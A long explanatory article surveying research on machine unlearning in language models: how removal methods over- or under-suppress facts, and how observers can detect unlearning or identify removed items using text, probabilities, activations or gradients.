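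Refusal-based removal trains the model to give a fixed reply, such as "I don't know". Its loss is the negative logarithm of that reply's probability, so the updates shrink as the reply becomes certain. At the first token, each city's logit falls by *s* times that city's probability. Astana's logit falls fastest while Astana is the most likely city, but if Astana became only as likely as Almaty, both logits would fall equally fast. With small steps, refusal training therefore does not tend to push the true answer below its rivals.

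Training a model to forget can produce a reply that a model retrained without the removed data might never give. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and then taught them to answer some questions with "I don't know". The phrase had not appeared in their earlier training, and the researchers think the models probably memorised it. When given the beginning of a biography instead of a question, a model trained this way still filled in the missing facts with at least 98% accuracy.

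### How traces change as training continues

If an unlearning method keeps raising a model's loss on an item, the signs that the model was trained on it should fade and then reappear in reverse. The loss starts below the level expected of a model that never trained on the item, rises to that level and ends above it. Observers who check only the finished model would miss the point when the loss looked natural.

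Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested models after every epoch (a full pass through the data) for 30 epochs. They used classifiers of images, shopping records and hospital records, deliberately overtrained to make the training items easy to recognise. In one case they applied gradient ascent to a small network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Membership inference accuracy on the forgotten photographs fell from 0.90 at the start to 0.75 at epoch 22 and 0.478 at epoch 29, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on the retained photographs was still 0.90 at epoch 22 but had dropped to 0.65 by epoch 29, so training after epoch 22 had damaged the network more widely.

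Another method, SFTC, trains the network to be confused about the forgotten items. It pushed accuracy further below chance, to about 40% with some networks on shopping records and CIFAR-10. An observer who noticed this could reverse every verdict and be right about 60% of the time.

Other runs did not follow the pattern. With SCRUB on the shopping records, the accuracy dropped to 0.50 almost immediately and then rose to about 0.54. With gradient ascent on a small network for CIFAR-10, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, and none of these classifiers was a language model. Tsiolakis and colleagues say that 30 epochs would usually ruin a model in practice.

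*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of a reversal in language models. The researchers took models that had already been through one of 14 unlearning methods on *TOFU* and trained them further in a way that keeps lowering the answer's probability even when it is already low. After NPO alone, five kinds of membership inference ranked a forgotten item above a fresh one 72% of the time on average. After the additional training, the figure was 17%, so the forgotten items stood out for looking too unfamiliar. Across all 14 methods, the average distance from 50% hardly changed, from 33 to 32 percentage points.

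Yin and colleagues used additional training to make the removal harder to undo, and it worked. After an attacker fine-tuned the models on 20 of the forgotten examples, the models' answers to other forgotten questions had an average overlap of 0.18 with the true answers, compared with 0.41 without the additional training. A developer who fears that someone will restore the knowledge may therefore have a reason to overshoot, even though overshooting makes the removal easier to detect. However, the additional training also made the models much worse at other tasks.

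### Overshoot and incomplete removal in one model

Before the additional training, most of these models had instead forgotten too little. Yin and colleagues found the point in each answer where the model was most uncertain, and compared the probability of the correct token there with that of the most likely alternative. In the smallest retrained model, the correct token was typically about one fifty-fifth as likely as the alternative. After NPO, it was about one eighth as likely, a ratio roughly seven times too high. Of 42 combinations of method and model size, 41 had a higher ratio than the retrained model. The exception was a model trained with gradient ascent and retain-set training, whose general abilities had collapsed.

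Yin and colleagues suggest that training on the retain set helps keep up the probability of the forgotten answers, because the retain and forget sets share much of their wording. About 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. When a method's pressure to forget weakens, training on the retain set can stop the probability from falling further. The level where it stops depends on the balance between these two effects, not on the retrained model.

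The average hides large differences. In the smallest models, the least likely correct tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹³, so some of them may be over-suppressed, depending on their probabilities in the retrained model. The measure may also miss the worst cases, because it examines the point where a model is most uncertain. In the five-answer example, the model ends up almost certain of Almaty, so this kind of test would tend to examine a different point in the sentence.

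How often a model has seen a fact also affects how well unlearning removes it. Krishnan and colleagues trained models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some ten times as often as the rest. After gradient ascent on questions about people's employers, the smallest model answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly, no matter how often it had seen the person's biography. But when it completed biographies, it was about 20 percentage points more accurate for the people it had seen more often, and larger models retained even more.

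The researchers found a similar pattern with real facts, such as the capitals of countries, in OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent fact in answer to questions, it still scored 99% or above on a true-or-false test of that fact.

The gradient ascent formula suggests that one reason is the weaker first push on facts the model is more sure of. If a model gives a frequent fact a probability of 0.999, the first push on it is 0.001*s*, a hundredth of the push on a rarer fact at 0.90. The same number of steps could therefore drive a rare fact far below its natural level and barely change a common one.

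*Leak@k* tests for remaining knowledge by sampling many answers to the same question. It measures the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* samples, which rose sharply with *k* for nearly all the methods tested. One question, based on a BBC article, asks for the new number of the 666 bus to Hel in Poland. A model treated with NPO produced irrelevant text when it always chose the most likely token, but one of 64 random samples began with the correct number, 669. The paper's explanation is that the first token of an answer can be unlikely while the rest stays intact, so once sampling happens to produce that token, the model completes the answer with high confidence. The first token may therefore be over-suppressed in a model that still holds the fact.

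However, a leaked answer does not prove that the removal was incomplete, because the retrained model also produced the leaked answer, 669, in one of its 64 samples. *Leak@k* introduces RULE, an unlearning method that reduces leakage on *TOFU* almost to zero even with 128 samples. On questions that a retrained model would sometimes answer correctly, such low leakage may be a sign of over-suppression.

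## Detecting that a model has been altered

An observer who has never heard of Nikolai Abilov won't know to check the probability of "Astana", so they have to look for signs of removal in whatever the model writes, including replies on subjects the developer did not mean to change. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found such signs in models treated with RMU and NPO. A simple classifier distinguished treated models from the originals with over 90% accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the removed material. Papernotes points out in its summary of the paper that someone trying to recover removed knowledge could use such a test to choose which models to attack.

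### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested four chat models, Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, which range from 7 to 34 billion parameters. They gave the same prompts to each original model and to versions in which RMU or NPO had removed hazardous knowledge, then compared them. The prompts about the removed knowledge came from WMDP. The unrelated prompts came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

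One kind of classifier used only the text of a reply. A separate language model turned the reply into a list of numbers, and a small two-layer neural network learned to predict from them whether the reply came from the original or the treated version. Another kind used the model's last activations before the logits, which requires access to the weights or a service that exposes more than most do.

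The classifiers were trained on a mixture of prompts, half from WMDP and half from MMLU. A text classifier for LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on WMDP prompts alone was 95.5% accurate on new WMDP prompts but only 51.8% accurate on MMLU and 55.2% on UltraChat, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the mixture raised accuracy to 78.9% on MMLU and 67.6% on UltraChat. The signs of alteration in a model's answers to hazardous questions evidently differ from those in its other responses, and a classifier has to be trained on examples of both.

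### When text is enough

The table shows the text classifiers' accuracy after RMU. The figures are the paper's, as listed on the *Unlearning Detection on WMDP* and *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* pages of Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results.

| Model | Prompts about the removed field (WMDP) | Unrelated exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% |
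| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% |

On unrelated questions, classifiers that use text alone reach the headline accuracy of 90% only for Yi-34B, and they are barely better than guessing for Zephyr-7B. Classifiers that use activations are generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated prompts after RMU for all four models, according to Papernotes.

NPO is far easier to detect than RMU. On WMDP prompts, every NPO detection result that Wizwand lists is between 99.7% and 100%. Even in Zephyr-7B, the model in which RMU was hardest to detect, text classifiers detected NPO with 99% to 100% accuracy on all three kinds of prompt.

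Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The largest model stands out in the table, but Qwen2.5-14B scores slightly lower than the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B on unrelated questions. The four models also come from four developers, so they differ in training as well as size. Comparing several sizes of one model family would be a better test.

These accuracies are for single replies, but an observer can collect as many replies as they like. If the Zephyr-7B classifier's errors were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 1,000 replies would be right about 99% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to meet both conditions. For example, a classifier might label 60% of replies "treated" whichever version wrote them, and a majority vote would then always give the same verdict. The observer would need to know how often the classifier labels an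 untreated model's replies "treated".

### Why RMU hides better than NPO

An RMU model's replies to hazardous prompts can reveal that it has been altered. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues show in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that pushing the activations towards a random vector, as RMU does, makes the model less confident about its next token. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of replies from the original Yi-34B and an RMU version. The perplexities differed clearly on hazardous prompts but were almost the same on unrelated ones.

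Because RMU's training protects the activations on harmless text, the model still answers ordinary questions well. Papernotes gives the example of an MMLU question about which of several methods are spatial clustering algorithms. Yi-34B answered correctly and gave a sensible explanation both before and after RMU. Yet the text classifier was 95.8% accurate on such questions for this model, so the wording must have changed in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

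NPO directly changes the probabilities of the model's answers, and its forgetting loss does not confine the change to one topic. In these experiments, NPO made the models worse at answering in general, which shows in their replies to unrelated prompts.

### The shift inside the model

To locate the change, Chen and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary. They arranged the activations in a matrix with one row per reply, subtracted the average row from each, and factored the resulting matrix *A* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions, ordered by how widely the replies spread along them. Multiplying a reply's row in *A* by the first column of *V* gives a score, the reply's position along the direction of greatest spread.

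Suppose each reply had only two activations, and four replies lay at (4, 3), (−4, −3), (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4). The direction of greatest spread is (0.8, 0.6). Along it, the first reply scores 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, the second scores −5, and the other two score zero. If a treated model's scores cluster around a different value from the original's, the treatment has shifted its activations along this direction.

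After NPO, the scores for Yi-34B shifted at the final layer, even on unrelated prompts. After RMU, they shifted at layer 13, in the part of the network that RMU had changed, but not at the final layer. Papernotes also reports shifts at layers 14 and 15 of Yi-34B and layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. A trace in several layers might be one reason the largest model was easiest to detect.

The classifiers nevertheless detected RMU from the final layer, where this score shows no difference. The difference could lie along less prominent directions, or in a combination of them that no single straight line captures. Chen and colleagues support the second explanation with a map made using UMAP, a technique for reducing data with many dimensions to a few. The two versions of Zephyr-7B formed separate groups on the map, but this is weak evidence because they used a form of UMAP that uses the correct labels to separate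 the groups. The classifiers' accuracy on prompts they had not seen is much stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an observer who knows that a model has been treated can tell if a particular prompt belongs to the forget set. They used statistics of the model's output, including entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Papernotes reports an accuracy above 70%. The treatment was meant to remove a hazardous field, so the observer only had to recognise a topic. That is easier than picking out one person's record from many similar ones, which is the problem Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) study in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*.

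### What the classifier needs to know already

Training the classifier requires correctly labelled replies from both an original model and a treated one. Someone who has these for the suspect model already knows that it was altered. An observer without them would have to make their own examples, for instance by downloading the public original, applying RMU to it and training a classifier on replies from both versions. That classifier might not work on the suspect model if the developer used a different method.

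If the original model is not public, the observer needs a classifier that works across models. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of one model before and after RMU and tested them on other models. They report that detection generalises strongly, but Papernotes reports that classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi transferred reasonably well while those trained on LLaMA transferred poorly. The experiments covered only RMU and NPO, and only the removal of WMDP knowledge, so these classifiers might miss the trace left by another method used to remove personal records.

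False alarms are a bigger worry. The classifiers learned to separate original models from unlearned ones, so they might also flag models changed by ordinary fine-tuning. A fair test would include models fine-tuned for tasks such as giving medical advice or writing code. Suppose an observer screens 1,000 modified models, 20 of them unlearned, with a classifier that catches all 20 but also flags 10% of the rest. Of the 118 models it flags, 98 are false alarms.

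A classifier's high accuracy does not show that the removal went too far. A retrained reference model would differ from the original, so a classifier might flag it too.

### Traces of ordinary narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to expect false alarms. It covers 33 models that researchers made by fine-tuning seven existing models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for narrow purposes. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The last six had been trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The other 27 had learned something new and had not been trained to withhold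 anything.

The method needs no labelled examples, but it needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each. They subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the differences. To translate the average difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the token it most resembles. For the cat-loving model, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers and the web text had nothing to do with cats.

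Adding the difference to the model's activations while it writes has an even more obvious effect. When a model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began recommending high-growth stocks.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases after asking each pair of models five further questions. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The trace was still present when the researchers compared each model with an earlier version that had no chat training, instead of the version from just before the narrow training. An observer may therefore not need a suspect model's immediate predecessor.

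Unlearning is usually narrow training too, because the forget set covers one field or a few people. It could therefore leave this kind of trace even if every removed answer ended up at its natural probability. The words in the trace might not show whether the model had learned or unlearned a subject, since a list of virology terms would fit both a model just trained on virology and one trained to forget it.

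Broader training leaves a much weaker trace. Minder and colleagues detected little or no trace after general chat training, and one of intermediate strength after training on a wider field. They think the narrow models have overfitted to what their training texts have in common. Mixing in unrelated text at one part to ten weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts the agents on average no longer identified even the general purpose of the training. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

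In Chen and colleagues' experiments, classifiers detected models unlearned with RMU and NPO even though both methods used retain data, and training on a retain set resembles this mixing and might be expected to hide the unlearning. A trained classifier can use differences too slight to show up as readable words, so it might also detect chat training that this simpler method misses.

### Suppression as a mark of ownership

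In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately create over-suppressed answers so that a developer can prove that somebody has copied a model. The developer makes the model forget the answers to 100 harmless questions and keeps the list secret. If a suspect model is unusually bad at exactly those questions, it is probably a copy.

The questions must be ones that other models would answer. GPT-4 wrote 500 candidates, the model to be marked answered each three times, and the researchers kept the 100 it answered most confidently. Before the treatment, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers to the selected questions an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.09 for answers to random questions. An unrelated model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same answers an average probability of 0.38, which is a rough estimate of the normal level for a model without the mark.

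The researchers then applied gradient ascent to the 100 answers, together with ordinary training on nine times as many general examples. They changed only a small set of added weights. The average probability of the answers fell to about 10⁻¹⁷, so none of the 100 can be above about 10⁻¹⁵. For a 20-token answer, a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ corresponds to an average of about 0.14 per token.

To check a suspect model, the owner counts the answers with a probability below one in a thousand. With text-only access, the owner instead counts the replies that share almost no wording with the original answer. All 100 questions passed both checks in the marked models. Marking Qwen2.5-7B lowered its average accuracy on 18 other tasks only slightly, from 0.640 to 0.631. Using 200 questions lowered the probability to about 10⁻⁴³ but reduced average accuracy to 0.593.

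An owner who knows the questions can easily find the mark, even without seeing probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues call it stealthy because the questions read naturally and a thief has no fixed reply to search for. Their stealth tests did not include a classifier like Chen and colleagues', which might detect the gradient ascent without the questions.

A thief can also weaken the mark by accident. After 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary conversations, 87% of the answers in a marked Mistral-7B were still below the threshold. The share fell to 61% after 5,000 steps and 23% after 20,000 as the model gradually recovered the answers. Blending the weights with those of an unmarked model weakened the mark less. In an equal blend, all 100 answers stayed below the threshold, though with one blending method the share fell to 11% when the marked model made up only a fifth of the mixture.

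## Finding which item was removed

Suppose an observer knows that a developer removed one fact from a model and has a list of candidates. In Abilov's case, the list might be five questions about him, one of which the developer trained the model to forget. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Using the model's weights, Deepak and colleagues' best method picked the right question 99% of the time. Judging by the model's text or its loss on each question was hardly better than guessing.

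### One removed question among five

Mou, Deepak and colleagues describe the experiment in detail in *FUMA*, a manuscript version of the same study. They made 258 treated versions of Llama-2 7B, an openly released language model, and removed a single question and its answer from most of them. Some questions came from *TOFU* and were about invented authors the model had learned about in fine-tuning. Others came from RWKU, a set of 2,878 questions about 200 real celebrities, such as Stephen King, whom the model had learned about in its original training. The abstract lists four removal methods, but the experiments used only gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the answer to be removed with ordinary training on retained data.

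The observer gets five questions without their answers and has to find the removed one. The other four can be about anyone in the easy version, but are about the same person as the removed question in the hard version. The table shows how often each method ranked the removed question first, mostly across 101 models.

| What the observer judges by | Access | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
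| GPT-4's opinion of the replies | Text | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | Probabilities | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Loss on the question with sampled answers | Probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Ratio of gradients in added and original layers | Weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the text test, GPT-4 read the treated model's reply to each question and chose the question it thought the developer had removed. It was right for 16 of 71 models (23%). The sample is small, and a judge with a true accuracy of 30% would score this low about one time in nine. In the hard version, the removed question was among GPT-4's top two choices 52% of the time, compared with 40% by chance, so the replies may contain a weak signal.

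Mou and colleagues left the celebrities out of the text test because GPT-4 might use its own knowledge to detect wrong answers. A real observer could do the same, although models also get facts wrong when nobody has removed anything.

The loss tests could miss over-suppression because neither reliably measured the loss on the removed answer. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the answer, but the simpler test measured only the loss on the question. The loss on "Where was Nikolai Abilov born?" could stay ordinary while the probability of "Astana" fell to one in a billion. The other test had the model write several answers to each question and measured the loss on the question and answer together, but the model would almost never write a heavily suppressed answer. Neither test therefore shows whether an observer who tried a list of possible answers would find one with an abnormally low probability.

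### Why the gradient gives the question away

The gradient of the loss on a question shows how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Choosing the question with the largest average gradient identified the removed item about 40% of the time in the easy version. A much more accurate method uses the way the researchers stored the removal.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, called an adapter. If *W* is a layer's original weight matrix, the treated layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices. The observer computes the gradients for both sets of weights and divides the average gradient size for the added weights by that for the original weights.

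The algebra suggests why this works. If *G* is the gradient for *W*, the gradient for *A* is *B*ᵀ*G* and the gradient for *B* is *GA*ᵀ. The gradients for the added weights therefore depend only on the part of *G* that lies along directions the adapter has learned. A question that is difficult for an unrelated reason tends to have large gradients for both *W* and the added weights, so the division cancels much of the effect. The adapter learned its directions while being trained to forget one question, so that question's gradient probably aligns with them best.

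Gradients in the added weights alone identified the removed question 79.2% of the time in the easy version, compared with 32.7% for gradients in the original weights alone.

Mou and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that removal creates a sharp bump in the loss around the forgotten question. They compared the curvature of the loss there with its curvature around the other candidates. The average difference was close to zero before removal and 0.24 standard deviations after it. If the candidates differed only in this way, an observer would pick the right one roughly 26% of the time, so the bump can explain only a small part of the result.

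The ratio also works on long lists. With 1,000 candidates, it ranked the removed question first 98% of the time, while the loss test never did with 50 or more candidates. The researchers then gave the observer only the names of the RWKU celebrities and all 2,878 questions about them, with no shortlist of candidate questions. The observer first used the ratio to find the three most suspicious names, then ranked every question about those three people. This found the removed question in 27 of 30 models.

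### What the 99% depends on

Computing the ratio requires an adapter that is separate from the original weights. A developer can instead add *BA* to *W* and release only the sum, which leaves an observer no added layers to examine. The 32.7% result for the original weights gives a rough idea of what might remain, but the researchers did not test merged models.

The researchers varied the adapter's rank, which sets how many directions it can learn, from 8 to 128. This made no significant difference, and they take it as a sign that the method might also work when a developer removes knowledge by changing all the weights (full fine-tuning). But these experiments all used a separate adapter, and they acknowledge that removal by full fine-tuning still needs testing.

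The removal was also unusually intensive, with 600 epochs on a single question and answer. Mou and colleagues chose this number because models often still answered correctly after fewer epochs. When asked where the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born, one model still gave the correct answer, Brussels, after 600 epochs. It changed its answer to Montreal only at the next check, after 700 epochs. Another model, asked what Elijah Tan writes, still named the right genre, humour, after 900 epochs, although by then it said that he "prefers to preach" in it.

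In eight models checked every 100 epochs, the ratio identified the right question at every check, including the first. It can therefore reveal an attempted removal even when the removal has not worked. The 99% result is strong evidence that a developer's training on a question leaves a trace in the gradient. It is not evidence of over-suppression, because the gradient does not show whether the answer has become too unlikely.

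Between 100 and 900 epochs of training, the removed question's lead over the next candidate grew from about 5% to 31%. Removing 20 facts about the same person instead of one increased the lead from about 7% to 134%. The researchers therefore warn that longer training and larger forget sets make a removal easier to detect, and that adapters make the problem worse. They suggest teaching the model plausible alternative answers instead, so that it becomes uncertain, but they did not test this.

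The other candidates were facts the model was supposed to keep. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can tell a removed fact from a retained one. It did not include facts the model never learned, which are the more important comparison for judging whether a removal looks natural.

### Retained, forgotten or never learned

A model may make up a date whether it has forgotten the real one or never knew it. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Monica Hughes, an invented person born on 21 March 1987. A model retrained without her biography gave her birthday as 26 July 1984, and a model treated to forget the biography gave it as 18 January 1987. The researchers count the second answer as successful forgetting, although the correct year could be a remnant of the original training. An observer who saw only one of these replies could hardly tell whether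 the model had once known the date.

Ordinary membership inference does not solve this problem because it cannot tell data a model has forgotten from data it never saw, as *Ita-Lib at SVELA* (Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero, 2026) points out. If a removal perfectly matched retraining without the data, no test of the treated model alone could tell the two apart.

In SVELA, a 2026 competition, teams tried to find which item had been removed from a model. In *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on biographies of invented actors in Italian, Spanish, French and German, with 20 facts in each biography. They applied five removal methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and training the model to say that it does not know. Teams received labelled examples and could inspect the weights of some models,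 but the organisers ran the final test on hidden models and new invented actors.

One task was to label whole identities as retained, forgotten or never used in training. The other was to label single facts, where a model might have retained an actor's career but forgotten his address. In both tasks, 64% of the questions concerned retained information, 16% concerned forgotten information and 20% concerned information never used in training.

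The organisers report results for four teams, which all trained classifiers on signals from the models:

- Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, recorded the logits while the model wrote a short reply and summarised them by their average, spread, extremes and entropy.
- Saha (2026), in *priyam_saha17 at SVELA*, combined activations from the final layer with several measures of the model's uncertainty.
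- Munis, Sabato and colleagues, in *MALTO at SVELA*, added measures of how much the model draws on each earlier token and how its activations change between layers.
- Yassine and colleagues used activations averaged over the last four layers, and entered only the task on whole identities.

### Comparing the scores with guessing

The competition ranked teams by macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of items the classifier puts in the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's items that the classifier finds. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and it is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so the small class of forgotten items counts as much as the large class of retained ones.

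For example, Saha tested three-billion-parameter models trained to say "I don't know". About 26% of the identities the classifier labelled "forgotten" really were forgotten, and the classifier found 15% of all forgotten identities, giving an F1 score of about 0.19 for that class.

A guesser who ignores the model can also score well above zero. If a class makes up a share *p* of the items and the guesser gives its label to a share *q* of them at random, the expected precision is *p* and the expected recall is *q*. When *q* equals *p*, the F1 score is also *p*. The shares of the three classes add up to one, so a guesser who uses each label as often as its class occurs gets a macro-F1 of one third (0.333), whatever the shares are. No other way of guessing does better on average, and labelling everything "retained" scores only 0.260.

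The table compares these guesses with the results for whole identities in the three-billion-parameter models.

| | Retained F1 | Forgotten F1 | Never used F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing in proportion | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Always "retained" | 0.780 | 0 | 0 | 0.260 |
| Saha | 0.674 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.356 |
| Munis and colleagues | 0.686 | 0.171 | 0.201 | 0.353 |
| Berta and Cerquitelli | 0.703 | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.328 |
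| Yassine and colleagues | 0.646 | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.311 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.766 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.285 |

The best classifier beat proportional guessing by only about 0.02. On single facts, the same team scored 0.335 with the smaller models and 0.334 with the larger ones, practically the same as guessing.

Berta and Cerquitelli scored 0.318 and 0.328 on whole identities and 0.288 and 0.284 on single facts, all below 0.333. They conclude that patterns of confidence are a useful signal, partly because these scores beat the organisers' baseline. But that baseline labels almost everything "retained", and a proportional guesser also beats it.

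The organisers also conclude that retained information is comparatively easy to identify, because the retained class has the highest F1 scores. The class sizes alone would produce this pattern. In the smaller models, about 64% of the identities that Saha's classifier labelled "retained" were actually retained, and random labelling would give the same share.

Whole identities may still carry a weak signal. With the larger models, the two best entries scored above 0.333 for every removal method, and both did best on models trained to say "I don't know". Answers to 20 questions about the same person also give a classifier more information than one answer does.

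Saha's classifier did much better during development, when it was nearly perfect on whole identities in held-out examples. This was probably because the same people appeared in the training and held-out examples, so the classifier could recognise a name instead of a sign of forgetting. Munis and colleagues saw performance drop steeply when they put different people in the two sets.

### Why the two experiments disagree

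Mou and colleagues ran 600 epochs of removal on one question, while the models in *FAME*, on which SVELA is based, went through a single epoch covering many people. None of the four SVELA entries used gradient size as evidence, so nobody knows whether it would have worked there.

Some of the "forgotten" facts in SVELA were probably never forgotten. Savelli and colleagues report that gradient ascent barely changed the three-billion-parameter models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the models' replies and the true answers about the people to be forgotten was 49.2 before gradient ascent and 49.7 after it, compared with 29.2 in a retrained model. A classifier cannot easily separate the facts meant to be forgotten from the rest if the model can still produce both.

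But incomplete removal should have made forgotten facts easy to separate from ones the model had never seen. In the same models, membership inference scored between 0.85 and 0.90 after all five removal methods, compared with 0.51 for the retrained model (0.5 is chance). So the signal was there, but the competition entries mostly missed it. The teams had only the questions, while the organisers also had the true answers. If the organisers' test used those answers, that would explain much of the difference, and the loss tests in *FUMA* would also have lacked the most useful information.

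Yassine and colleagues argue that stronger unlearning leaves less for an auditor to detect, while Mou and colleagues found that more training made detection easier. Both can be right, because the trace of a removed item can fade as training continues and then reappear in the opposite direction when the model over-suppresses the item.

### What each level of access allows

With text alone, the clearest sign comes from refusal-based removal. When asked for Monica Hughes's birthday, a model treated this way replied, "I'm not well-versed in that subject", while the retrained model made up a date. Savelli and colleagues call such replies a telltale sign that the model has seen the information before. In the smaller model, overlap with the true answers about forgotten people fell to 0.1, far below the retrained model's 29.2, so the removal clearly suppressed those answers in the text more than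 retraining did. An observer can search for refusals like these, but when the model gives a plausible wrong answer, observers have so far been able to learn little from the text about which fact is missing.

Probabilities should reveal more if the observer knows what to measure. The owner of a model marked with ForgetMark can easily find the suppressed answers, but only because the owner already has a list of them. Mou and colleagues also tried two measures that don't require the answers, the entropy of the next token and the probability of the most likely token, but neither outperformed their main tests.

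*FUMA* compares questions with one another, so a question that has a high loss in any model can look more suspicious than a removed one. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) avoids this problem by setting a separate standard for each item. In its attack on image classifiers, the attacker uses many models of their own to learn what output to expect for each image. This attack was far more accurate than one that used the same rule for all images. A similar attack on a language model would require many trained models, which only a well-funded observer could afford at full size.

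An observer with the weights can identify a removed question almost perfectly if the developer used a separate adapter and trained it intensively. Without the adapter's gradients, the observer picks the right question from five candidates only about a third of the time, and in SVELA the classifiers that used activations barely beat guessing.

Having the model from before the removal also makes the removed item easier to find. When Mou and colleagues ranked questions by how much their loss had changed, they found the removed one 49.3% of the time in the easy version, up from 19.8% with the treated model's loss alone. In the hard version, the figure was only 25.3%. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. The paper's reasoning is that predictions for forgotten images should change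 more than those for retained ones, so someone with both versions could identify the forgotten images even after a perfect removal.

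## Refusals as a sign of what is hidden

If a model names the birthplaces of 199 invented authors but declines to name Nikolai Abilov's, anyone can spot the exception without seeing the model's probabilities. A model retrained without Abilov's biography would probably guess a city instead.

### How much a refusal tells an observer

Suppose, for illustration, that a treated model declines 90% of questions about a removed item and 3% of ordinary questions of the same kind. A refusal is then 30 times as likely for a removed item as for an ordinary one, so it multiplies by 30 the odds that the developer removed the item. This factor is called the likelihood ratio.

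The starting odds also affect how sure the observer can be. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer removed exactly one of the candidates and that each refusal is independent evidence.

| Number of candidates | Before any question | After one refusal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 88% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 13% | 82% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 8% | 73% |

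With 200 authors, one refusal is weak evidence that the developer removed a particular author, because the model would also decline the same question about six or so of the others. The chance that this author was removed is about 13%, and it falls to about 1.5% if the observer thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the developer removed anyone.

Several refusals may also share a cause unrelated to removal. If the model declines because Abilov's name looks unusual, repeating the question adds almost no evidence of removal. Asking different questions about Abilov, and the same questions about other authors, helps to rule out such causes.

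An ordinary answer is also evidence, in this case that the item was not removed. At these rates, the model answers 97% of ordinary questions but only 10% of those about a removed item, so an answer divides the odds of removal by almost 10. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* uses a similar likelihood argument but treats an answer as almost no evidence. That would be right if the model still answered most questions about the removed item. If it declined only 30% of them, for example, an answer would divide the odds by 1.4.

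### Finding removed questions from text alone

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured how much a single reply reveals about what was removed. They trained Llama models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred reply was a version of "I don't know", and the rejected one was the true answer to a question about an invented author. The researchers then asked matching questions about authors the models had never seen, and scored every reply for signs of refusal, such as a first-person opening or words like "not" and "cannot".

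The removed questions scored higher than the new ones 61% of the time in a model with one billion parameters, 73% with three billion and 88% with eight billion. The figure was about 50%, or chance, for a retrained model, and it was also near chance for most of the other ten removal methods tested.

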